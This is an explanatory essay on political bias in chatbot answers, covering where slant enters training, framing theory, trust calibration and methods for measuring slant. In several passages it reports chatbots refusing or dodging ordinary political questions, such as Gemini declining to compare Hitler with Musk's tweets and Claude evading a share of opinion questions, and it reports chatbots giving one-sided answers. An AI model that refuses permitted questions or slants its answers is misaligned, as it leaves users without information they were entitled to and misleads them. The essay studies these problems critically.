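# Bias in what chatbots report, bias in how they present it, and how far users trust them

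## What a chatbot's answer contains and what it means to trust one

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that produce an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Many people now use chatbots to look things up. In the international survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 38% of respondents had done so in the previous week. An answer can mislead these users if it contains a false statement, or if all its statements are true but their choice, order and wording favour one side of a dispute.

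Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues asked a range of models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) quotes from two of the answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and it left out victims' families and the possibility that the penalty deters crime. A Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. American readers judged the Alibaba answer left-leaning. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that they rated an answer from Gemini to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as leaning fairly far to the right.

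The passages that Harrison quotes do not conflict on any claim of fact. A reader could confirm that executions are irreversible and that the states disagree, and still leave one answer leaning toward abolition and the other undecided. Hall chose the death penalty partly because people may agree about its basic facts but disagree about which values matter most.

When two sentences give the same facts in a different order, whichever fact comes last sounds like the conclusion. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a made-up pair of sentences shows this effect more clearly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one such pair. The first sentence is "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims". The second swaps the halves, so that the controversial claims come first and the warm reception last.

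Knowing roughly how a chatbot produces its text makes it easier to say what kind of difference this is and why a reader would believe either version.

### How an answer comes about

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. Errors of fact can enter at this point because the text contains mistakes, and also because it has gaps, which the model fills with something that merely reads like an answer (a "hallucination"). Slant can enter too. Companies choose which text to include, and no collection gives every view equal room. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Washington Post that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated,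 industrialised, rich and democratic people, as Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

Post-training comes next. People or other models write example answers or score the ones the model produces, and the developer adjusts the model towards what scores well. If raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", the model can learn to guess. It can also learn to favour one side of a debate because raters find that side's arguments more reasonable, even if nobody has approved a false sentence.

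Researchers dispute which of these stages contributes more of the slant. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with the chat versions the same laboratories had made from them. The models read short invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had strayed over the border, and had to pick the country that acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then pick the other country. Six of the seven base models were near neutral, and their chat versions showed much stronger preferences between countries. The starkest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model had learned mainly from Chinese-language text but showed no significant preference for or against China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about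 18 to 1.

In six of the seven families, post-training also moved the model in the direction its maker's nationality would suggest, with Western models shifting against China and most Chinese ones towards it. The evidence for this pattern is weak. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China.

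Other studies have found different results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that combined different pretrained models with different sets of instruction data and found that the finished models' biases followed the pretrained model. But the experiment measured cognitive biases, the kind of skewed judgement that psychologists study in people, and political lean may behave differently. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traces a single model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. The model showed some bias after pretraining, about twice as much after the first round of post-training, and more after each later round. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less bias in how instruction-tuned models treat politicians, countries and companies than in how base models do, the reverse of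 what Bladon and Bent found.

These studies measure different things, and the models Bladon and Bent tested are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. Pretraining and post-training probably both matter. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal. If so, post-training could be exposing some preferences formed during pretraining.

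All of this happens before the user types anything. When a question arrives, the model also receives the developer's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which can change the slant of an answer without changing the model. Hall's team found that readers considered answers less biased when the model was instructed to take a neutral stance. Even an instruction about length may matter. For the Post's test, Schaul capped every answer at 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. The complaint is fair, since a short answer has to leave out most of an argument, but the word limit does not fully explain why some answers were one-sided. On *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, the models from Google and Anthropic fitted opposing views into 30 words, while OpenAI's answered that the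 decision should be overturned.

The user also influences the answer. Asking why a policy failed, for example, assumes that it did. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), all seven models in the main analysis shifted towards whatever position a question took for granted, and in the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) such assumptions had a larger effect than politically loaded vocabulary. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. For example, if a user once mentioned their workplace, ChatGPT may take it into account when they later ask how to vote, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

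Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, which supplies recent facts along with any errors on those pages. The choice of sources can slant the answer too. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In the audit, 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has political ties, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But even if every sentence a chatbot takes from such a site is accurate, the reader still gets a political network's selection of the news.

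### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about whether a chatbot is biased often mean different things by the word. In statistics, bias is systematic error. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased, while one that is randomly two degrees too high or too low is only imprecise. By this standard, a chatbot that gets many election facts wrong is unreliable, and it is also biased if its mistakes tend to help the same party. To show this bias, a researcher needs to know the correct answers.

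Most political studies instead measure partisan lean, meaning where an answer falls between left and right. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's political views with the parties' positions, and found that the models were closer to parties of the left. A view on a policy is not a mistake like a wrong date, so, as Exler and colleagues point out, checking the data will catch a hallucination but not a partisan lean. Hall goes further and argues that contested questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so researchers can only place answers relative to one another.

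Phan and colleagues use a third meaning of bias, the unequal treatment of comparable cases. They point out that someone who hates cats has no particular bias against them if he dislikes all animals equally. They asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for criticism of Christianity and then of Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered criticism of particular laws and movements, and carefully separated these from ordinary Muslims. Each answer looks defensible when read alone, and most users read only one. A weakness of the method is that someone has to decide which cases are comparable. A person who thinks that criticism of a minority religion calls for more care than criticism of a majority one will reject the pairing before looking at any answers.

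A chatbot can be free of bias in one of these meanings and still fail its user. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done society more harm. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the individual, which was a terrible answer even though it took no side. Conversely, a correct statement may help one party, and readers who dislike its implications may think it slanted even though it contains no error.

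### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most cited definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor it. For a chatbot user, this means being willing to accept an answer without checking it.

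Mayer and colleagues argued that people judge a source on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the person judging good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person judging finds acceptable, so two users with different political principles can disagree about whether the same conduct shows integrity.

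All three are perceptions, which can be wrong. The trustworthiness that matters for an audit is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of what its users think.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, mostly managers and employees. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They replaced ability with performance (what the machine does), integrity with process (how it does it, and whether its procedures suit the task) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). This helps with chatbots because a user can ask whether a procedure is fair without assuming that software has a character.

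Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or rely on one without much faith in it. In Simon's survey, 75% of the people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. But when asked why people use AI, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. How often people use chatbots is therefore a rather poor measure of how much they believe them.

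More trust is not always better. Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust can also do harm, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

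The right level of trust in a chatbot depends on the task, because its ability varies from one task to another. In February 2026, researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best three answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. Accuracy dropped sharply when a question rested on a slightly false premise, and it was markedly lower in Hindi. A study by the company Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a paragraph can contain several errors and a multiple-choice answer only one. Still, a user who learned to trust a chatbot on headlines would trust it too much on elections.

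### Accurate and slanted at once

Ability, benevolence and integrity are related, but Mayer and colleagues stress that each can vary independently of the others. They imagine a highly able manager who looks after one employee but whose dealings with other people are questionable. They leave open whether the employee should trust him, but suspect that the employee would wonder when the manager would start treating him like the others.

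A chatbot that gets its facts right, helps its user patiently and slants its account of a dispute is in much the same position. It scores high on ability but low on integrity, at least for a user who believes both sides deserve a hearing. The companies claim to follow a similar principle. OpenAI told the Post that it had built ChatGPT "to be objective by default", though in Schaul's test its model gave only left-leaning arguments on most of the questions. (OpenAI could not replicate the result.) Mayer and colleagues count consistency between words and actions as part of integrity. A stated aim is no more reliable when it is openly partisan. The social media site Gab advertises its model Arya as conservative and Christian, but in the same test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

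Users can check a chatbot's ability much more easily than the balance of its answers, because anyone can look up a figure. Lee and See observed that people infer from a machine's good performance that the process behind it is sound. This inference goes wrong when an answer is slanted. If a chatbot leaves an argument out of its case for abolishing the death penalty, the omission adds no false sentence for the user to find. Well-calibrated trust would be high for the figures and lower for the balance of the whole answer, but a reader who thinks the source is neutral has no reason to make that distinction and will not look for the missing argument.

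## Bias in the facts and bias in the presentation

Factual errors, such as a wrong date, are different from faults of presentation, such as a missing argument. On most political questions, there are far more relevant true claims than an answer can include, so any answer contains only some of them, in a certain order and in certain words. If one of the claims in an answer is false, the answer contains a factual error. If the claims are all true but mostly support one side, the answer has a fault of selection. If two answers make the same claims but the wording or order of one favours a side, they differ in style. Selection and style together make up the presentation.

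These faults amount to bias only when they recur in the same direction. A single wrong unemployment figure is a mistake, but a chatbot whose wrong figures keep making the government look better has a factual bias. Similarly, an answer may leave out a good argument because it is short, but a chatbot that keeps leaving out one party's arguments has a presentation bias.

The weak point of the definition is its imaginary list of relevant true claims. Someone has to decide which claims belong on it, and the two sides of a dispute would write different lists. Selection is also harder to check than factual accuracy, because the checker needs to know what is missing. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system of language models that debate whether a news article is biased. In a sample of 100 biased articles that the system had wrongly judged unbiased, 46 were biased by omission and another 32 by a one-sided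 choice of sources.

### Three answers about crime

A hypothetical town recorded 400 crimes five years ago, 500 last year and 450 this year. The mayor, who has held office throughout, is running for re-election, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the town is getting safer.

| Answer | True or false | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Crime fell by 10% this year, from 500 offences to 450." | True | Selection that favours the mayor |
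| "Crime is 12.5% higher than five years ago, up from 400 offences to 450." | True | Selection that favours the mayor's opponents |
| "Crime fell by a quarter this year." | False (it fell by a tenth) | Factual error that favours the mayor |

The two true answers leave opposite impressions, and a fact-checker would reject only the false one.

Style can also slant a single figure. "Crime dropped to 450 offences this year" and "The town still suffered 450 crimes this year" give the same count. Even an answer that includes all three years has to end with either the recent fall or the longer rise.

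### How framing research and economics draw the line

Communication researchers often treat selection and style together as framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as picking out parts of a situation and making them stand out in a text, so as to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A writer can make a point stand out by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. In that frame, certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause and were condemned as atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

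Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out is also part of it, and that reporters can follow all the rules of objectivity and still pass a frame on. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news covered a real debate between politicians who wanted war soon and others who wanted sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the debate, so coverage that was fair to both camps left it out too. A chatbot can do the same. If the resident asks what to do about crime, it may compare more police with longer sentences, treat both proposals fairly, and never mention youth programmes or street lighting.

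*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalency framing changes the wording but keeps the information logically the same, as with "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". Emphasis framing directs attention to different considerations, as when a candidate talks about the economy instead of foreign affairs. In the crime example, "down 10% on last year" and "still at 90% of last year's level" are equivalent and differ only in style. Choosing the one-year comparison over the five-year one is emphasis framing, done here by selecting which fact to report. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out that most political issues involve quantities, so equivalent wordings are available on almost any subject.

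The best-known demonstration of equivalency framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

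Critics have questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves more hope for the other 400 than "400 people will die" does. If the students read the descriptions this way, part of the reversal is reasonable, because they were not choosing between quite the same things. The wording may therefore have changed what some readers took the facts to be, even in this classic example of presenting the same facts differently.

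The distinction also affects how objectionable a frame is. Druckman argued that a preference that flips between equivalent wordings is arbitrary, and that policy in a democracy should not depend on it. But a person who changes their mind after hearing a new consideration may be reasoning well, and Druckman concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently. This is a fair defence of emphasis in a public debate, where an opponent will soon supply the other consideration, but a weaker one for a chatbot's answer if the user reads nothing else on the subject.

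*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) organises the economic theory of media bias around a more formal model. In this model, a news outlet gathers raw facts, *s*, and publishes a report, *n*. Its reporting strategy is the rule that turns *s* into *n*. Two outlets differ in bias if their rules differ in a way that would tend to move a naive reader to the left or the right.

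Gentzkow and colleagues then separate distortion from filtering. Under distortion, the report has the same form as the facts, so one can check whether the two match. Under filtering, the report has room for less than the outlet knows, so the outlet must select some facts or compress them into a summary, such as an endorsement. The researchers illustrate filtering with coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. The outlets reported different details, all of which could be accurate: only Fox News mentioned that American forces had captured eight people, only the New York Times reported the anger of Iraqis, and only Al Jazeera reported civilian bodies at the hospital.

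Distortion resembles factual bias and filtering resembles selection, but the match is imperfect. Gentzkow and colleagues count needlessly withholding information as distortion. In their example, an outlet cannot invent scandals but can hide them, and it hides one party's scandals more often than the other's. Every scandal it reports is real, so by the definitions used here it is biased in selection. Gentzkow and colleagues also loosely group loaded framing with distortion.

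Their model does show an important difference between the two kinds of bias. Distortion has a natural zero, since a report can match the facts. Filtering usually has none, so one can only compare one slant with another, as Hall argues about contested questions. Even a rule that reports the average of the facts is not inherently more correct than other rules. For some decisions, the best rule is to always pick the facts most favourable to one side. For example, a shopkeeper deciding whether to buy an alarm may want the most worrying crime figures in town.

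### "Every sentence is true, so the answer is not biased"

A company whose chatbot stands accused of bias might reply that the critics have found no errors. Spelled out, the defence runs like this:

1. Every sentence in the answer is true.
2. A true sentence cannot mislead.
3. An answer can mislead only through its sentences.
4. An answer that does not mislead is not biased.
5. Therefore the answer is not biased.

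The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

A true sentence can mislead through what it leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much relevant information as the conversation requires, and that they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves unsaid. When the resident asks whether the town is getting safer and reads that crime fell by 10% this year, they will conclude that crime has not risen over the longer term. The chatbot didn't say this, and it could have added "though it is higher than five years ago" without contradicting itself. But the resident now believes something false because they made the kind of inference that ordinary conversation depends on.

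Psychologists use the term "paltering" for deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. It is hard to say whether a chatbot does anything deliberately, but the resident is misinformed either way. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives a real example from a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that "only half" of respondents thought ARD's programmes were politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. It left out the views of the remaining respondents, who made up more than a quarter of the total. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* also cites research in which readers judged cherry-picking much less harshly than falsehood, which makes cherry-picking a safer way for a communicator to mislead.

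Leaving out a denominator, such as population, causes a similar problem. Suppose the invented town grew from 40,000 people to 50,000 over the five years. It then had 10 crimes per 1,000 residents at the start and has 9 now. "Crime is 12.5% higher than five years ago" is still true of the count, but a resident who concludes that they are in more danger is probably wrong. Giving all three annual counts would not fix this, since they also leave out population. Adding true claims does not reliably correct a bad selection, because someone has to know which claim is missing.

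Accurate but misleading stories may have done more damage during the Covid-19 pandemic than false ones. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how vaccine stories on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. They found that accurate but misleading content cast 46 times as much doubt on vaccines as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, according to *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024).

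The factor of 46 compares total estimated harm, which depends on how many people saw each kind of story. A flagged falsehood did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw one, while reports of rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed stories on the site. A report of one death, without the number of people who were vaccinated safely, makes the risk look larger than it is. The estimate calls for caution because fact-checkers examine only some posts, so an unflagged story may be inaccurate, and because Allen, Watts and Rand predicted people's intentions from survey experiments instead of observing who got vaccinated. Still, a factor of 46 leaves a lot of room for error, and counting only false statements would have missed most of the estimated harm.

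Gardiner and colleagues also describe a pilot experiment that varied selection and style separately. A language model wrote news articles about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise of March 2023. The researchers varied the selection by supplying either 16 positive or 16 negative facts, and the style by changing the tone, quotations and opinions. Reading a single article with a slight slant in either selection or style shifted people's view of the event, and negative slants had the larger effect. The pilot covered only one event and used news articles, not chatbot answers.

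An answer can mislead through false balance even when each of its statements is true. Both halves of "Some residents think crime fell this year, while others disagree" may be true, but giving them equal space suggests that the question is open when the police figures settle it. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) classify false balance as a framing bias and note that it is hard to spot because it looks neutral.

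Chatbots sometimes present several viewpoints when a direct answer may be more appropriate. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on opinion questions based on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought these questions called for a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether this is false balance depends on whether you regard the questions as settled, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of the desired answer was subjective.

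Wording can also bias readers more subtly, by implying a cause. "Crime fell by 10% after the mayor hired twenty officers" is true if the hiring came first, but most readers will infer that the officers caused the fall. Replacing "after" with "because" would make that causal link a factual claim, which would need evidence and might well be false. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques of covert political bias, with agency and causality as a separate category. Another category, information selection, includes "nut-picking", which means presenting the most extreme members of a group as typical of it.

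Value-laden terms can make people disagree about whether a sentence is true. A critic and a supporter of the mayor will disagree about "The mayor's heavy-handed policing continued this year", for example, because records can show how many arrests the police made but not whether they were heavy-handed. Even terms that seem interchangeable can affect opinion. In American surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, 44% to 48% of people would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

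The company can instead draw the narrower conclusion that its chatbot's answer shows no *factual* bias. This is correct if all the claims in the answer are true, but it does not address a complaint about selection or style.

### Where the line blurs

Some words carry both a factual claim and an attitude. In the Samarra coverage, Fox News wrote that American forces had killed "Iraqis", and the New York Times wrote of the killing of "insurgents". "Insurgents" implies that the dead were fighters, which Al Jazeera cast doubt on by reporting that the only bodies at the hospital were civilians'. If swapping one word for the other changes what must be true for the sentence to be accurate, the disagreement is at least partly about fact.

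The test works badly for words like "heavy-handed", and people often disagree about style. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for several kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Raters who had read that linguistic bias means biased word choice gave an average of 3.77, while those who had read that it means demeaning labels gave 2.97 for the same pool of articles. Agreement was low even among raters who shared a definition, at 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.56 for political bias, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A critic who calls an answer "loaded" may therefore be noticing something that other readers don't see.

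A more serious challenge is that accuracy itself might lean to one side. If so, a developer could not remove the slant without adding errors. The evidence cited most directly for this concerns reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's draft answers during post-training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found.

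The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. This preference was especially clear on climate and labour unions, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

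This result doesn't show that left-leaning positions are more often true, because most of the sample pairs that Fulay and colleagues print are statements about what people *should* do. In one pair, the first statement says a woman should have the right to choose an abortion and the second says abortion should be illegal. Science can't settle that question, so a program trained to recognise true statements was scoring sentences that are not true or false in the ordinary way. Its preferences must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from associations it picked up in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple word patterns could explain the lean and found that they probably did for only one of the four collections. They leave the cause open. The models were also tiny by today's standards. The experiment does show that a developer can train a system on apparently apolitical facts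 and still get one with a political lean.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that chatbots inevitably lean left because developers train them to be harmless and honest. In practice, he writes, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly progressive concerns. Honesty means following the best evidence, which conflicts with views such as climate change denial that are more common on the far right. He concludes that critics who demand neutrality are in effect asking for a less honest or more harmful chatbot.

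The part about honesty has some force, because if one party denies a well-established fact, a developer who softens the correct answer for the sake of balance introduces a factual error. But this applies only to questions of fact. Climate science can show that emissions warm the planet without showing whether a carbon tax is better than subsidies for nuclear power.

The part about harmlessness is weaker. Hagendorff himself grants that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. If so, the lean follows from the values developers chose, and they could have chosen others. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, so telling a chatbot to avoid harm does not tell it which side to take.

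Other findings suggest that part of the lean has nothing to do with truth. Exler and colleagues, who compared models with German parties, found that the language of the conversation affected the models' political views, even though the facts about German policy are the same in every language. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that the models it tested lean left because they learned from similar online text, most of it Western and progressive. That is a conjecture, and Hagendorff thinks that post-training matters more. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model to treat paired left-wing and right-wing topics more evenly, and it also became more helpful. This is evidence against the claim that the lean is inevitable, but it does not quite refute it, because they did not measure whether the model stayed equally honest.

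Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible because every available position favours someone. The moderate view is itself a political view, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They add that training data and human raters introduce biases, and that a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

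They conclude that developers should aim for approximations, and they describe eight. A chatbot can refuse a question, answer a nearby one, set out all the reasonable views or label its own answer as biased. A developer can make a system respond in the same way to every user, let it mirror each user's politics or publish its known leanings. A market with many differently biased chatbots might also be balanced as a whole. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusal is even-handed but unhelpful, and it can keep people from learning their rights. Setting out all reasonable views requires someone to decide which are reasonable, and it can create false balance.

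Fisher and colleagues raise one objection to their own thesis, which is that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept the values it rests on. For instance, one can avoid justifying a policy by claiming that one way of life is better than another. A harder objection is that an approximation needs a target. A system that mirrors each user and one that treats all users alike move in opposite directions, so they cannot both be getting closer to the same thing. Choosing between them is a choice of values, and calling both "approximations" somewhat obscures this. The practical advice is still useful, because a developer can notice that a chatbot lists the drawbacks of one party's policies and the benefits of the other's without being able to say what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

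### Correcting for a slant

If no presentation is perfectly neutral, it matters a lot whether readers can correct for the slant. This is sometimes easy, even when the source gives false figures. If a police department always adds 50 to its crime count, a reader who knows this can subtract 50 to get the true count. Gentzkow and colleagues make the same point about any distortion that adds a constant, and note that it does real damage only to readers who take the reports at face value.

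When a source selects which facts to report, a reader who knows the selection rule can correct their beliefs but cannot recover the missing facts. Suppose that nobody in the invented town has seen the crime figures. Crime is equally likely to have risen or fallen since last year. The same is true since five years ago, and the two changes are independent. A neutral source tosses a coin to decide which comparison to report. A slanted source reports a fall whenever it can, and tosses a coin only if both comparisons give the same result. The resident reads that crime has fallen since last year. What is the chance that it has also fallen since five years ago?

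If the source is neutral, the chance that the other comparison also shows a fall is one half, because the report gives no information about it. A slanted source always reports this year's fall when it is the only one, but only half the time when there are two. Given the report, two falls are therefore half as likely as one, and the chance drops to one third. A resident who knows the rule will use the lower figure, but one who believes the source is neutral will stay at one half and be too optimistic about the town, even though everything they read was true. The informed resident also learns more from an unwelcome report, because the slanted source reports a rise only when both comparisons show one.

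In practice, few people know what rule a chatbot follows. Readers often know a newspaper's politics, but a chatbot has no comparable label, and its slant can vary by topic and may change with the wording of the question. Phan and colleagues note that people often see language models as neutral authorities. Knowing about the bias may not be enough either, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about it.

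Readers may also be slowest to suspect a slant that they share. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news firms that build a reputation for quality by slanting their reports towards what their customers already believe. The model predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth. Later events can provide that evidence for a forecast, but they can't show readers that a chatbot left out an argument.

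## How slant is measured separately from accuracy

A fact-checker can compare "crime fell by a quarter" with the police figures. Researchers have no similar record of what a balanced answer would contain, so they measure slant in other ways. Some ask ordinary people which way an answer leans, which measures perceived slant. Others compare the answer with deliberately partisan text, with a written standard of objectivity, or with the same model's answer to a mirrored question.

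### Headlines about same-sex marriage

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the side a model takes, the content it selects and the wording it uses separately. They asked eleven open models to write news headlines on 14 contentious topics and collected 1,000 samples per topic from each model. For same-sex marriage, they asked for ten headlines about the topic, then asked the same model for headlines in favour and headlines against. The supportive headlines included "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry", and the hostile ones included "Same-Sex Marriage Undermines the Sanctity of Marriage".

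A separate program converted each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let the researchers calculate how similar two headlines were. For every headline written without instructions to take a side, they found the closest supportive headline and the closest hostile one. The model's stance is the side that these headlines resemble more on average, and the strength of the stance is the gap between the two averages. If the average similarity were 0.80 to the supportive headlines and 0.57 to the hostile ones, the model would support same-sex marriage with a strength of 0.23, or 23%. The larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 had this score, while the smaller version scored 3.3%. The researchers measured stance on ten of the topics, and only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral.

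They analysed content by checking the headlines for 15 general frames, such as economics and morality, and by counting the people, places and institutions named in them. On same-sex marriage, the four models used a broadly similar mix of frames and differed most in how often they raised fairness and equality. The smaller Llama model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, and the Chinese model Yi-34B mentioned it far less often than average.

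A classifier labelled the wording of each headline as positive, negative or neutral towards the things it named. The larger Llama model, Yi-34B and the Arabic-English model Jais all scored as supporting same-sex marriage on the stance measure. The wording of their headlines was consistent with that stance, negative towards bans on same-sex marriage and positive towards the couples or the movement behind it.

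None of these steps checks whether a headline is true, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how hallucination affects their measure. A model from the French company Mistral wrote a headline in which Pope Francis urges world leaders to end the death penalty, "Citing Infallible Moral Principle". The method counts the mention of the pope and classifies the headline's tone whether or not he cited such a principle.

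Conversely, a true headline can score as slanted. The larger Llama model wrote "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", which correctly describes American law but probably resembles the supportive headlines more than the hostile ones. This model mentioned legalisation in 32% of its output on the topic, compared with 15% for the smaller version, so part of its higher stance score may come from repeating a real court ruling. That choice might be slanted, or it might be what any headline writer would pick as the main news on the subject.

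Comparing scores between models is also risky because each model is scored against partisan headlines it wrote itself, and one model's hostile headlines may be milder than another's. Bang and colleagues do not claim to know what a balanced set of headlines would contain, and in their analysis of content and wording they only compare the models with each other.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) introduced a test based on full answers to the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: liberal and charged, liberal and mild, neutral, conservative and mild, and conservative and charged. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is being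 invaded and asks why the government doesn't send the military, while the charged liberal version calls border enforcement racist and refers to children dying.

OpenAI scores the answers for five kinds of bias, which it calls axes. The examples below are invented answers to a resident of the town in the crime example, who asks, "Why has the mayor surrendered our town to criminals?"

| Axis | What counts as bias | Example |
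|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | "You may feel that the mayor has 'surrendered'." |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance | "The mayor has abandoned you, and it is a disgrace." |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the mayor should lose the election." |
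| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate viewpoint or omitting others, when the user did not ask for one side | The answer gives the five-year rise in crime and leaves out this year's fall |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss local politics." |

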